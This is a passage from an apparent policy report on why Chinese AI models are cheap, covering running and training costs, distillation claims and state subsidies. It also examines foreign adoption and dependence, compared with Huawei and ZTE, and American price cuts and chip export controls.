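Osaji describes two further techniques that many Chinese developers use. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a text, and in a long conversation these take up a lot of memory. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, compresses these results so that the same chips can handle more conversations. This also helps explain why DeepSeek can charge so little for stored text. Multi-token prediction produces answers faster by predicting several tokens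 at a time instead of one.

Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this efficiency to the US export controls, which left DeepSeek with weaker chips. But the methods are public, and American developers use mixture-of-experts designs too. Efficiency can explain why AI prices have fallen everywhere, but it explains a gap between Chinese and American prices only while one side is better at it or has more reason to pursue it.

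DeepSeek's price for V4.1 Flash probably reflects what the model costs to run, because hosts with no claim on Chinese public money could match or undercut it. Eleven companies were offering the October version the day after its release, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Relace charged $0.05 for input and $0.60 for output, and InferenceNet charged $0.08 and $0.50. DeepSeek's own lowest rates were $0.15 and $0.60.

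But some of the hosts may be losing money to attract customers. On OpenRouter, the listed price of the same model fell to $0.03 and $0.20 on 24 November and was back at $0.15 and $0.60 two days later (overfeed.news, *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, 2026). The cost of chips and power does not change fivefold in two days, so the lowest prices are poor evidence of what the model costs to run.

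DeepSeek's reported accounts, like the hosts' prices, suggest that it charges more for access than its models cost to run. *DeepSeek V4-Flash Has the World's Lowest Running Cost*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that by August the company was earning $400 million to $500 million a year from hosted access, with a gross margin above 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, so running the models would take less than 50 cents of every dollar earned. The figures come from unnamed people at a time when DeepSeek was preparing to sell shares and would benefit from flattering numbers. But the hosts' prices would be hard to explain if DeepSeek were losing money on every request.

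DeepSeek also raised its prices in the autumn. In May it had announced a permanent 75% cut for its larger model, V4-Pro. That model's output price was $0.87 per million tokens at the end of August, according to ChangeRadar's *DeepSeek*. In Franzen's list two weeks later, it was $1.98, or $3.96 at peak times. The Flash model's output price also more than doubled between the July and September versions.

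DeepSeek doubles its rates on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time, when Chinese offices are busiest. Any supplier short of chips would price this way, since chips that stand idle overnight earn nothing. The schedule also means that a customer who works office hours in New York always pays the lower rate, but a state-funded campaign to win foreign users would have little reason to raise prices during the European morning.

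### What the models cost to train

The best-known figure for Chinese training costs is misleading. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that training its R1 model had cost $294,000 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rental rate of $2 per chip-hour, that would rent the chips for only about twelve days.

The $294,000 covers only the last stage, in which DeepSeek taught an existing model, V3, to reason step by step. It leaves out the training of V3 itself, which DeepSeek had earlier put at about $5.6 million. The V3 figure in turn excludes earlier research and experiments, and neither figure includes salaries or the purchase of the chips. American companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an entire research programme, so their spending is not comparable with $294,000 for one stage of one model.

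Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026, nearly 700 times the R1 figure. They also quote Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, who says Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American companies. Lee's claim is much more believable, and it fits Epoch AI's comparison of computing budgets at Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu. Following is cheaper than leading, partly because a follower already knows which approaches work.

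Training costs, like the training grant in the earlier example, affect whether a developer can stay in business rather than what it charges for an answer. If DeepSeek keeps half of $450 million in annual revenue, it has about $225 million a year for everything else, enough for roughly one $200 million model and little more. Z.ai's entire 2025 revenue of $105 million would have paid for about half of such a model. Investors, including some governments, have to cover the difference.

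### How much comes from American models

Distillation may have shifted part of the training cost onto American companies. A developer that trains on a stronger model's worked answers does not have to pay experts to write them or use as much computing power to find them by trial and error. This makes a model cheaper to develop, but does not by itself make a model of a given size cheaper to run.

American companies and officials have made three main accusations. Early in 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, and Microsoft's security team reportedly detected accounts linked to DeepSeek extracting data on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic said the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run similar campaigns, involving more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In July, after Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 on coding tests, the White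 House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3.

This evidence varies in strength. Anthropic can see the requests that reach its own servers, so it is in a good position to know how many there were, but it cannot see how much they improved the Chinese models. Kratsios wrote that the government had "information" about Moonshot but did not publish it with the accusation. He also wrote that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, and had used others in Thailand. If so, better chips may have contributed as much to K3's quality as distillation did. Despite the accusation, Kratsios called legitimate uses of distillation vital to open innovation.

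Researchers have also looked for traces in the models themselves, and Kotasthane and colleagues cite two such studies. In one, K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude when asked what it was. In the other, Kimi K2 used software tools in a way that resembled Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 more closely than Anthropic's own models resembled one another. A model could pick up the name from text written by Claude, which is all over the internet. Close similarity in tool use is less likely to be accidental, but it does not show how many answers Moonshot used or where it got them.

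The best sign that distillation matters is that Z.ai's next flagship model is reportedly late partly because American companies got better at blocking distillation. None of this evidence shows how much money distillation saves. It probably helps explain how Chinese companies stay only a few months behind on small budgets. It explains much less of the price per token, since a hosting company that played no part in training the model can charge the same price.

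### Who gets the public money

China supports its AI industry in many ways, and most of the money goes to companies that build or rent computing. Kotasthane and colleagues, Osaji, and Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* describe the main forms:

| Support | Document or amount | Who receives it | Effect on prices abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute vouchers | Provincial schemes that cover 20% to 50% of cloud costs for training | Developers that rent computing | Indirect, through lower development costs |
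| Cheaper electricity | "Eastern Data, Western Compute" plan, 2022 | Data centres in western provinces | Small, and only for models run there |
| Planned data centres and a shared computing network | 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–30) for siting | Companies that rent spare capacity | Small where older chips are good enough |
| Government guidance funds | Many separate funds | AI startups and cloud companies | Indirect, by keeping more competitors in business |
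| Third national chip fund | $47.5 billion, May 2024 | Chip companies | Little until Chinese chips are plentiful |
| State bank credit | No single budget | Companies that can borrow from state banks | Unknown |
| Purchases by state-owned companies | No single budget | Chinese technology suppliers | Indirect, through revenue at home |

None of this support, as described, depends on how many foreigners use a model. It therefore differs from the export subsidies in strategic trade theory, which pay a company for each unit it sells abroad.

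The vouchers are the most direct help to developers. If renting computers for a training run costs $20 million, a 30% voucher is worth $6 million. This helps the developer afford the training but gives it no reason to charge less for the model afterwards. The published range doesn't show how much each province pays out in total or how many applicants get the full rate.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 10 cents an hour, compared with perhaps $2 an hour to rent the chip. Halving the electricity price would save less than 3%. If a Chinese chip needed three times as much power for the same work, the saving would still be only about 8%. Cheap power has more effect on how many data centres China can run than on the price of using a model.

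A government stake in a company is a subsidy only if the government accepted worse terms than a private investor would have. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) links to a report that Zhipu, now Z.ai, had raised $257 million in a series of state-backed investments by March 2025. The company's value rose about ninefold in the six months after it listed in January 2026, so any local government that still held shares would have made a large profit. That profit does not show whether the original terms were worse than a private investor would have accepted.

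Cheap credit is the hardest subsidy to measure. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that China's controls on moving money abroad keep household savings in state-dominated banks, which can then lend at artificially low rates. Savers pay for this by earning less interest, so the subsidy does not appear in any budget. Cloud companies and data-centre builders probably benefit more than young startups, which have little collateral.

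Even under generous assumptions, subsidies explain only a limited part of the low prices. If DeepSeek spends 50 cents to earn a dollar and a government secretly pays half of its running costs, the highest voucher rate, then the full cost is a dollar and DeepSeek would only break even without the help. It would have to double its prices to restore its margin. V4.1 Flash would then charge $2.40 per million output tokens at peak times, still far below the $10 of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and the $40 of GPT-6.2 Astra. A subsidy of this size could explain a twofold difference in price, but the actual differences are eightfold and thirty-threefold. Most of the rest comes from the size and quality of the models and the American companies' profit margins.

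The calculation covers only running costs, and public support may well be larger in training, where it decides which companies exist.

### State strategy or a price war at home

Osaji attributes the low prices to a state strategy. In this account, Beijing wants its models to spread internationally, and it has worked to make computing cheap because open models are hard to earn money from. The government decides where companies may build data centres, pools their spare capacity and moves heavy computing to western provinces, where energy is easier to get. Under its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan of September 2024, the Foreign Ministry then offers these models, along with expertise and infrastructure, to developing countries.

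The government launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute" in 2022, when it could hardly have been planning to export cheap chatbots. Osaji also explains that Beijing took control of where data centres were built because local governments were racing to build them without a realistic idea of demand. That looks more like a response to an investment boom than part of a plan to export AI. The government's diplomacy, which promotes models that companies had already made cheap, is better evidence of strategy.

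Lin argues that market forces drive China's AI industry as much as the state does. In May 2024, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% for business customers, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. The companies were competing for Chinese customers, and the cuts ruined smaller Chinese rivals. Chinese commentators call this *neijuan*, or involution, meaning competition so intense that everyone works harder and nobody gains. Lin expected DeepSeek's 75% cut in May 2026 to set off another round of price cuts.

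Government money still matters, but it doesn't serve a single purpose. Over thirty provincial governments back their own AI companies, and some invest in companies based in other provinces. Anhui's plan for AI cites competition between regions as the reason for its investments, rather than national security or instructions from Beijing. Each province wants to produce the next DeepSeek. Their combined subsidies lower prices mainly by keeping more developers in business than the market would support, and those developers undercut one another. The earlier calculation of running costs doesn't include this effect.

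By early 2026, developers had registered 820 large language models with China's internet regulator. Kotasthane and colleagues see the same pattern in AI as in solar panels and electric cars. The state signals that an industry is important, cheap capital flows in, and companies build far more than the country can use. They then sell the surplus abroad at prices that foreign competitors cannot match. In solar power, this left China with over 80% of every stage of panel manufacturing.

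The comparison is useful but imperfect. A solar company with idle factories can make more panels and export them. China has too many AI developers and poorly planned data centres, but it is short of the advanced chips that the best models need. Spare capacity can therefore push down the price of models that run on older hardware, such as small ones for factories, while Moonshot still has to turn customers away. Open models also remain available after the boom in a way that unsold panels do not, because anyone can keep running a published model if its developer goes bankrupt.

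Putting a number on such subsidies takes an investigation like the European Commission's into Chinese electric car manufacturers. In October 2024 the Commission set extra duties of 7.8% to 35.3%, depending on the company, to offset the public support it had found. These percentages can't simply be applied to AI, because the costs of a car and a model are so different. But if Chinese AI developers received support worth 35% of their prices, removing it would raise Kimi K3.1 Pro's output price from $10 to $13.50. It would still be cheaper per token than Opus 5.5, but more expensive than GPT-6.1 Sol.

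State strategy and a price war would also affect future prices differently. If prices are low mainly because there are too many competitors, prices should rise as companies fail or merge, even if Beijing wants foreigners to keep getting cheap models. Kotasthane and colleagues report that the industry has begun to consolidate around a handful of large developers. DeepSeek's autumn price increases could be an early sign of this, though a chip shortage and the planned share sale would explain them equally well. If the state were determined to keep foreign prices low, it would have to start paying for that directly as the price war faded.

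Company accounts could narrow the range of estimates. Companies listed in Hong Kong, including Z.ai, have to report government grants, and DeepSeek may have to publish similar figures if it sells shares. The accounts would show the size of grants, but not the value of cheap loans or discounted electricity, or any support that reached a developer through the company it rents chips from.

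## Where cheap models are used and what their users come to depend on

Cheap Chinese models can bring China influence only if people abroad use them and would find it hard to stop. Nobody has counted these users, so researchers rely on partial measures, and their results differ widely.

### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The Chinese total passed the American one in summer 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, so one company is largely responsible for China's success.

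Download totals depend heavily on who counts and what they include. Lambert and Brand's figures give China 56% of downloads, but Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the past year for the site as a whole. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, which was an unusually high month. Six months at that rate would total about 920 million. Part of the difference may be that Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and other models that don't write text.

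A download is any request for a model's files. A company whose automated tests fetch a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches a large model once, copies it to its own servers and serves millions of customers with it adds one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to remove duplicates, but most researchers have only the public counts.

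Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to Hugging Face figures in Tencent Tech's *In the past seven months, US open models copied China's homework*. Download totals are therefore a poor guide to the use of large models such as Kimi K3. When Lambert and Brand compared models with others of similar size, the American models gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, and Nemotron 3 Super, from Nvidia, had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek's V3.2 had far fewer than expected.

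A derivative is a model made by adapting another. Making one takes more work than downloading a model, so derivatives are better evidence that people are building on it. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Alibaba says that Qwen has over 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face's August report counted 151,448, as Constellation Research notes. Many of these probably have few users, since 86% of all models on the site have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. But a company that adapts a model for its own use has no reason to publish the result, so the counts probably miss some derivatives.

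South Korea is an example of how quickly developers can change which models they build on. Accounts based there published 1,845 models between January and August 2026, of which 49% were built on Chinese models and 36% on American ones. In 2023, the Chinese share was 1.2% and the American share almost 80%. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports these figures in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, but they come from a Korean think tank, Rockbridge Network Korea.

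### Text processed and money spent

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) measured use directly by analysing over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models. Chinese open models' weekly share of tokens was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks of the second half of 2025. Their share averaged 13% over the year, about the same as that of open models from all other countries combined.

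Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 31% at the start of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the company's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Seven Chinese developers accounted for 87% of open-weight tokens in the last eight weeks of that period, according to ifeng's *OpenRouter annual report* (2026). Multiplying the two shares gives Chinese open models about two thirds of all tokens on the platform. A narrower count agrees fairly well. In the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, and that excludes Chinese models outside the top nine.

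This reverses the earlier finding that closed models kept about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic despite costing far more. OpenRouter attributes the change to open models becoming good enough to work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In terms of the first pricing game, customers who had needed the better model could now use either.

Agents also distort the measure. They resend earlier text at each step, so the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for the average human request. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. One programmer with a busy agent can therefore add more tokens than dozens of people asking questions, and much of the count is text the model has already processed.

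Chinese models have won much of the cheap, high-volume work on OpenRouter but only part of the expensive work. Closed models, nearly all of them American, still take almost three quarters of spending there. If they handle 22% of the tokens, they earn roughly ten times as much per token as open models. According to *China's large language models extend their lead in API use* (Chen, 2026), the largest category of spending is writing software, where Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10%.

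OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service designed to make switching easy. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the figures exclude developers' own services, large cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. Long's *Chinese open models reach 41% of downloads, passing the US* reports that open models from all countries handled nearly a third of requests in June 2026 on Vercel, another platform for software developers.

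Surveys cover some of the companies missing from these platforms' data. In late 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated from a survey that Chinese open models accounted for only about 1% of American companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Its estimate also predates the surge on OpenRouter, so the share is surely higher now. Managers who answer surveys may also not know which model is inside a product their company has bought. Long cites a UBS report from June 2026 in which about 60% of companies had restricted their AI spending in some way. Those restrictions give companies a reason to send simple tasks to cheaper models.

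### What American companies do with them

The best account of American companies' use of Chinese models comes from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published it on 20 November. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

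Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operations for each. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and its use of that model became public only after an independent developer recognised it. These details appear in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

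Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use of the models doesn't appear in any measure of revenue. It hardly appears in downloads either.

The chairmen chose these companies because of what they were already doing, so the three cases can't show how common the practice is. But other companies have made similar choices. Fortune (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters moved document-review tasks from Claude to an in-house model adapted from Qwen, and that Harvey, a legal technology company in which OpenAI has invested, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, praised Qwen in October 2025 as "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China (2025). Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier models for routine work (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*,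 2026).

### Africa, India and Southeast Asia

The evidence from developing countries is mostly announcements and single projects. In 2025, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI adapted Qwen to Uganda's many languages, which the large American developers had largely neglected. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model alongside it. Alibaba sells companies in Southeast Asia and Africa access to Qwen through its cloud platform, and Rai argues that few rivals have the same reach. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, but the estimate mainly covers use of a free chatbot, which people can easily abandon.

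India has treated hosted access and open weights differently. In January 2025, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, and the Indian company Krutrim soon offered them on its cloud. In the same week, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. The two decisions are compatible because a model on an Indian server does not have to send any data to China.

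In 2025, Malaysia's government announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips. It retracted the announcement within a day, under pressure from the United States. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) observes that this revealed both Chinese ambitions and American leverage over Malaysia's choices. The American objection to Huawei's chips also suggests that hardware is easier to control than models. Washington can press a government not to install foreign servers, but anyone in Malaysia could still download the model.

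### How a free model could tie users down

Suppose a health ministry downloads a free Chinese model and trains it further on its own records, a step known as fine-tuning. Its engineers write software that uses the model, test how it fails and learn to work around its quirks. To run the model, the ministry rents computers from a Chinese cloud company that offers it ready to use. If later versions run best on Chinese chips, the ministry may buy those for its own data centre. It can then switch to the next Chinese model with little work, whereas switching to an American model would mean repeating much of this process.

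Adopting a cheap model doesn't always make users dependent on it or on its home country's cloud companies. Fine-tuning changes the weights of only one model, but a ministry can reuse its records to adapt another. Engineers who can manage one open model can learn to manage a second. Any cloud company with enough chips can run the model if the licence allows it, and Airbnb's arrangement doesn't use a Chinese cloud.

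Using a Chinese model still ties users only weakly to Chinese chips. Sharma reports that moving one to American chips takes only days. Chinese companies are trying to strengthen the tie. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in an unfamiliar number format, which it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When it released its next major model in spring 2026, chips from eight Chinese companies could run it on the first day.

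In Sharma's account, the most important link is the last one, the next release. A country that can't train its own models needs new ones from someone else to keep up, however many old ones it has. How much a supplier could demand for a new release depends on what the user would lose by refusing.

Suppose the ministry has ten applications, and moving each to an equally good American model would cost 5, or 50 in total. The old model is worth 100 to it, and the next Chinese release would add 30. If the Chinese developer charges for the release, the ministry will pay at most 30, because it can refuse and keep using the old model. If the ministry had only hosted access, the developer could also cut off the old model, and the ministry would pay up to 50 to avoid switching.

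The most the supplier can demand is the smaller of the cost of switching and the loss from staying put without its help. With four applications, switching would cost only 20, so that would be the limit whether or not the ministry had the weights. Downloaded weights therefore mainly protect users for whom switching is expensive. The protection also fades as the ministry misses new releases. If it goes without two releases worth 30 each, it loses 60 by staying with the old model, so the limit rises to the full switching cost of 50.

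So far, switching seems easy for most users. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model that was part of a larger system, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. Aubakirova and colleagues found that new open models could go from no users to substantial traffic within a quarter. On OpenRouter, the number of Chinese models in the top nine rose in a year from one, MiniMax's M2, to six. Users could leave just as quickly, at least on a platform built for switching.

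China also has many model developers, so if Moonshot charged for its next model, the ministry could switch to Alibaba or DeepSeek more easily than to a developer outside China. Beijing would have far more leverage than any one company if it restricted all the Chinese developers at once.

### The Huawei and ZTE comparison

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models to the phone and internet network equipment that two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, supplied around the world. In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked.

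Removing the equipment has been much more expensive than Congress expected. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to help carriers replace it, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and Congress had to provide another $3 billion. Six years on, the carriers haven't finished. They have to pay not only for new equipment but also to keep customers connected while they rebuild their networks.

Outside the United States, credit mattered as much as price. Chinese state lenders financed Huawei's customers, and a Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the terms. In 2006, ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in such credit for a national network. Unlike Western lenders, it didn't ask Ethiopia to open up its economy in return. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years.

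The speed of the deal also had disadvantages for Ethiopia, which awarded enormous contracts without competition and took on repayments that lasted over a decade. When it wanted to expand the network, it divided the work between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power, but it was still choosing between Chinese suppliers.

Huawei remains the world's largest seller of telecom equipment despite American efforts against it. It has also declared more patents essential to 5G than any other company, though not every declared patent turns out to be essential. Sharma argues that China gained its power from being the supplier everyone had to return to, and points out that nobody has publicly confirmed that a state used a Huawei backdoor for spying.

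The two technologies differ in what a customer buys and what it can keep:

| | Huawei and ZTE networks | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| **First payment** | Expensive equipment, on cheap state credit | Free weights, but costly computing |
| **If the supplier stops helping** | The network ages without parts or updates | The model keeps working, and others can modify or host it |
| **Finding it later** | Inspectors can see the equipment | Developers can rename a model and put it inside other products |
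| **Replacing it** | $4.98 billion for American networks | Almost nothing for most uses at DoorDash, six months for one |
| **Reason to return** | Repairs, expansion and the next generation | The next release, and perhaps cloud services or chips |

The comparison with radio equipment is weakest for a company like Airbnb, which runs a free model on American hardware and owes nothing for it. The chairmen are right that such a model can be harder to find than a radio on a tower, as the case of Cursor showed. But it isn't necessarily hard to replace once an engineer has found it, since no crew has to climb a tower.

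Dependence is strongest where a government buys a whole system. A Chinese data centre with Huawei chips, a state loan and a Chinese model would make a country dependent on China much as Ethiopia's network did, mainly through the loan and the chips. No known Chinese support for AI yet matches the credit behind Huawei's sales. The main subsidies go to developers and data centres in China, while most foreign users of open models have downloaded them for free, without a loan.

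The chairmen also see an intent to create dependence. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is good evidence that some people in the Chinese system hope for dependence, but weaker evidence that it exists. The chairmen's own material from DoorDash suggests that it is still shallow.

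### Buying from both sides

Governments that adopt Chinese models have often watched or lived through the telecom deals, and many try to avoid relying on one country. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has built versions of SEA-LION, its models for Southeast Asian languages, on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as well as on Qwen. This costs more than using a single base, because the team has to adapt and test each one, but it gives the programme much of what it would need to switch. In the ministry example, a second working model might reduce the cost of switching from 50 to 20, which would also reduce the most that either supplier could demand.

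A government can also run one country's model on another country's cloud. According to Sharma, African projects that aim at national control of AI rely heavily on American clouds and grants. These projects can run an open Chinese model on those clouds, but they would then depend on the United States for computing and on China for new models. It is unclear whether this is safer than depending on one country, since either could disrupt the project.

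The United States has given these governments reasons to hedge too. In January 2025, it introduced a rule that capped how much AI computing power most countries could import, then withdrew it in May. China has considered limiting exports of its most advanced models.

China's diplomacy tries to make Chinese AI more attractive to countries that are hedging between suppliers. In July 2025 China published an action plan that offers developing countries help with AI skills and infrastructure, and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi presented a year later. Huawei has separately promised training for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Sharma. American companies run similar courses, and any such course can lead trainees to prefer one company's products.

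WAICO could matter more if it began to organise loans, shared data centres or technical standards, because these made the telecom deals hard to leave. For now, a member can attend its meetings, use Gemma for one service and Qwen for another, and buy Nvidia's chips for both. A better sign of growing dependence than WAICO membership would be if programmes like AI Singapore stopped maintaining a second base model because too many of their tools and staff skills had become specific to Qwen. Leaving Qwen would then be expensive, whatever their governments had signed.

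### Supplying a technology or using it well

The House report and Sharma's essay both assume that a country gains power by supplying technology to others. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a reason to doubt this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which can improve almost every industry. Ding argues that the countries that rose furthest were those that spread such technologies most widely through their own economies, and that these often weren't the countries that dominated the newest industry.

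Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and standardised production across its industries, and it became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States because of its strength in consumer electronics and memory chips. But American companies used computers more widely, and Japan never caught up. Ding attributes much of the difference to education that produced large numbers of ordinary engineers rather than a small group of brilliant inventors.

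Three industrial revolutions (Ding also studies Britain's) are a small sample, and the United States had other advantages over Germany, including a larger population. But the distinction between supplying a technology and using it is still useful here. Suppose a free Chinese model saves foreign companies 100, of which 5 returns to China as cloud fees, and saves Chinese companies 100, all of which stays in China. Chinese developers would need twenty times as much use abroad as at home to bring the country the same income. No amount of use by Airbnb or DoorDash would be enough, because they pay Chinese developers nothing.

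By Ding's argument, American companies that use Qwen are strengthening the American economy with a technology that Alibaba paid to develop. An official in Beijing who accepted this argument would care less about OpenRouter's rankings than about whether hospitals and factories in poorer provinces were using AI. China's government does seem to care about this, since its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Free models also serve that goal, so supporting them could benefit China even if every foreign user left.

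Ding's theory is about economic growth over decades, but supplying others can bring a state other kinds of power sooner. A state whose companies dominate supply may be able to write technical standards, or threaten to withhold the next release in a crisis. The threat is stronger the harder it is to switch, so it works best against countries that have few engineers and no second supplier. A ministry with one overworked technical team may take years to replace its Chinese models, while a large American company can replace most of them at once.

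## How the leading state responds to cheap competition

American developers and the US government have both responded to cheap Chinese models. Developers can change their prices, block accounts and publish their own weights, while the government can restrict who buys advanced chips and which models its agencies use. Some of these responses conflict. For example, licence requirements meant to keep chips from China also make it harder for a Malaysian company to buy American chips.

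### Cutting prices

In the first pricing game, the leader had one model and one price, so to match the lagging supplier it had to charge everyone less. A leader with two models can avoid most of that loss. If it keeps its best model at 3 and adds a small one at 1 that is slightly better than the lagging supplier's, it wins back the forty price-conscious customers and its revenue rises from 180 to 220. But some customers of the best model may switch to the small one, and the leader loses 2 in revenue for each who does. If more than twenty of the sixty switch, it earns less than it would have without the small model.

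OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in the summer of 2026. In June, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and $1 and $6 for the much smaller Luna. On 30 July it cut Luna's prices by 80% (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). It cut the prices of Terra, the model in between, by only 20% (Liu, 2026, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, and in August it cancelled a planned price rise for its mid-range Sonnet 5. An industry insider quoted in Guancha's *Chinese AI Pushes Prices Down, and US Giants Cut by 80%* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, summed up the strategy as cutting the middle and defending the top.

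Within months, the two companies were doing less to defend high prices for their top models. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 22 September they released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. By October, the newest Sol model cost $2 for input and $10 for output, about a third of the June output price.

Chinese competition was one cause of these cuts. OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task, which Woolf reproduces, suggests that Luna at its old price would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled a 75% price cut the day before Kimi K3 came out, and Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, describes the cut as a response to Claude's gains as well as to Chinese models.

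Price cuts can leave the leader with less money for research. Suppose a model costs 0.1 per use to run and its developer cuts the price from 1 to 0.2. Five times as much use would restore the revenue. But the amount each use leaves for research and everything else would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, so use would have to grow ninefold to restore that money. If the earlier estimate that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1% holds for a cut this large, the developer would recover its revenue but not the money for research.

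The average price customers paid the main American developers fell by nearly a quarter between mid-July and mid-August, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data that Guancha cites. At the lower price, use has to grow by about a third to keep revenue level. Before the cuts, use of American models on OpenRouter was growing faster than that. It rose by two thirds between May and June, while use of Chinese models tripled, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. American developers' revenue could therefore have kept rising while their prices fell, so lower prices alone are poor evidence that Chinese competition has reduced their research.

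A lagging supplier whose models are cheaper to run can respond to a price cut with a deeper one. Even after the 80% cut, Luna cost nearly twice as much per task as DeepSeek's V4-Flash, although the two performed about equally. DeepSeek apparently felt little pressure to cut prices further, since it raised them in the autumn. American developers also kept most of the valuable work. Liu reports that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly thirty kinds of task on OpenRouter.

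### Restricting chips

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain products to certain buyers. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since 2022 to limit the computing power Chinese developers have to train and run models. American chipmakers lose sales as a result, and their Chinese competitors gain customers.

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip export controls in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to judge applications for certain sales to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, under a rule titled *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). This made it easier to get approval to sell Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory. The US government approved sales to ten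 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

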